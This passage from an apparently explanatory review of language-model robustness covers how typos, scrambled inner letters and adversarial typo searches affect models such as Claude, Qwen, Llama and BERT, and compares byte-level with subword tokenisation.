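In a separate test on typos, missing words and extra spaces, Claude's average loss fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points when it wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning was slightly worse when the question contained these errors.

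In programming tasks, damaging words or spacing in the instructions cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the damage into the program, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number". A misspelt name can stop a program from running even if its logic is correct, so these scores exaggerate how badly the models misunderstood the task.

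None of these tests covers the strongest models of 2026. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 don't show how much accuracy those models would lose, since even with two successive Qwen models of the same size, one lost nine times as much as the other.

### What scrambled words still reveal

A model can recover a misspelt word only if enough information remains. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how much information English loses when the order of the letters inside words is ignored. They sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically, as RobEn does in its codes for scrambled words, so "form" and "from" become identical.

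They applied this to the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 1,372 of its 1,094,782 different word forms, about 0.12%, became identical to another. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, raised the share to 1.27%.

The 1,372 words make up only 0.12% of the list of word forms but about 2.5% of running text, because the list is full of rare names and odd strings, while "from" and "could" are very common. The words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words.

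Context usually shows which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word in its original sentence and had BERT choose between the possible words. BERT chose correctly 96.58% of the time. It identified "form" in 99.7% of cases but "spectre" in only 39.1%, often choosing "sceptre" instead. The rest of each sentence was unscrambled, so accuracy would probably be lower if every word were scrambled.

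Scrambling therefore destroys very little information, which helps explain why RobEn lost so little accuracy by ignoring the order of inner letters. If a language model fails on a scrambled sentence, the cause is more likely to be how it processes the text than missing information.

The tokeniser is a likely cause of errors on misspelt words. As with "beuatiful", it may split "peorsn" into pieces unrelated to "person", so the model has to learn from examples that "peorsn" means "person". Sperduti and Moreo cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that large language models recover scrambled words more from the letters of the word than from its context. This suggests that models learn a good deal about spelling, despite receiving words as tokens rather than letters.

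*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study how typos affect a model's internal activity. These autoencoders break the activity down into many features, only a few of which are normally active at once. Typos activated features that were inactive for the clean text and mostly irrelevant to it. Further training based on this finding made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, more robust.

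Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and another on the same text with the inner letters of each word sorted. After 500,000 training steps, the first averaged 0.712 on eight language tasks and the second averaged 0.675. After 2 million steps, the second reached 0.709. This confirms that most of the useful information survives sorting, but it doesn't prove that sorting does no harm, because the first model had no extra training. The researchers did not test any recent large language model.

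### Models that read bytes or characters

A byte-level or character-level model avoids the problem with "peorsn" because it receives individual letters. Its inputs for "person" and "peorsn" contain the same six units, three of them in the same positions. The model still has to learn that the order of the middle letters matters less than which letters they are, but it can apply what it learns to words it has rarely encountered.

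Tao's group and Altıntaş's group found such models more robust than most subword models to text damage not aimed at any particular model. Neither result shows how such a model would perform at the size of the leading commercial systems.

The drawback of byte-level models is that they have to process roughly four times as many units, because a subword token covers about four letters of English on average. A standard Transformer compares every unit with every other, so it has to make about sixteen times as many comparisons. Designers can reduce this computation by combining neighbouring bytes inside the model, but most large language models still use subwords, partly because they need fewer tokens.

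### Typos chosen to spoil an answer

An average over random typos can hide a weakness that an attacker would find. The Korean study repeated its tests with two more random sets of typos, and no model's accuracy varied by more than 0.57 points in any condition. The average is therefore reliable, but a model could still fail on different questions each time.

Romanou and colleagues measured this effect. They gave each question in many altered versions and marked every answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). They then split the variance of these marks into two parts:

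$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

Here Y is the mark, D is the question and P is how the question was altered. The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second is large when a model answers the same question correctly in one version and wrongly in another.

Suppose a test has two questions with ten versions each. A model answers the first correctly in all ten versions and the second in five. Its average accuracy is 75%, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance across versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125, so two thirds of the total variance comes from changes in wording. An attacker who could try all ten versions would always succeed on the second question, leaving a robust accuracy of 50%.

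In the real tests, this share was over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and roughly half for most of the open models. It covers paraphrases, added quotation marks and other changes as well as typos. It also includes any random variation in the models' answers, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. The share still suggests that a search for harmful changes would find many more failures than the averages show.

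In 2024, Gan and colleagues searched for typos that harm a model's performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports that they found a small number of typos could substantially reduce performance on reasoning tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried Charmer on Llama 2 in 2024, but for classification rather than reasoning. The models in both studies are now old, and the newer studies described here all used random typos. The newer studies' scores are therefore only upper bounds on robust accuracy, which could be much lower.

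In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo note a lack of new methods for handling misspellings since large language models arrived, and suggest that the likely reason is the high cost of experiments.
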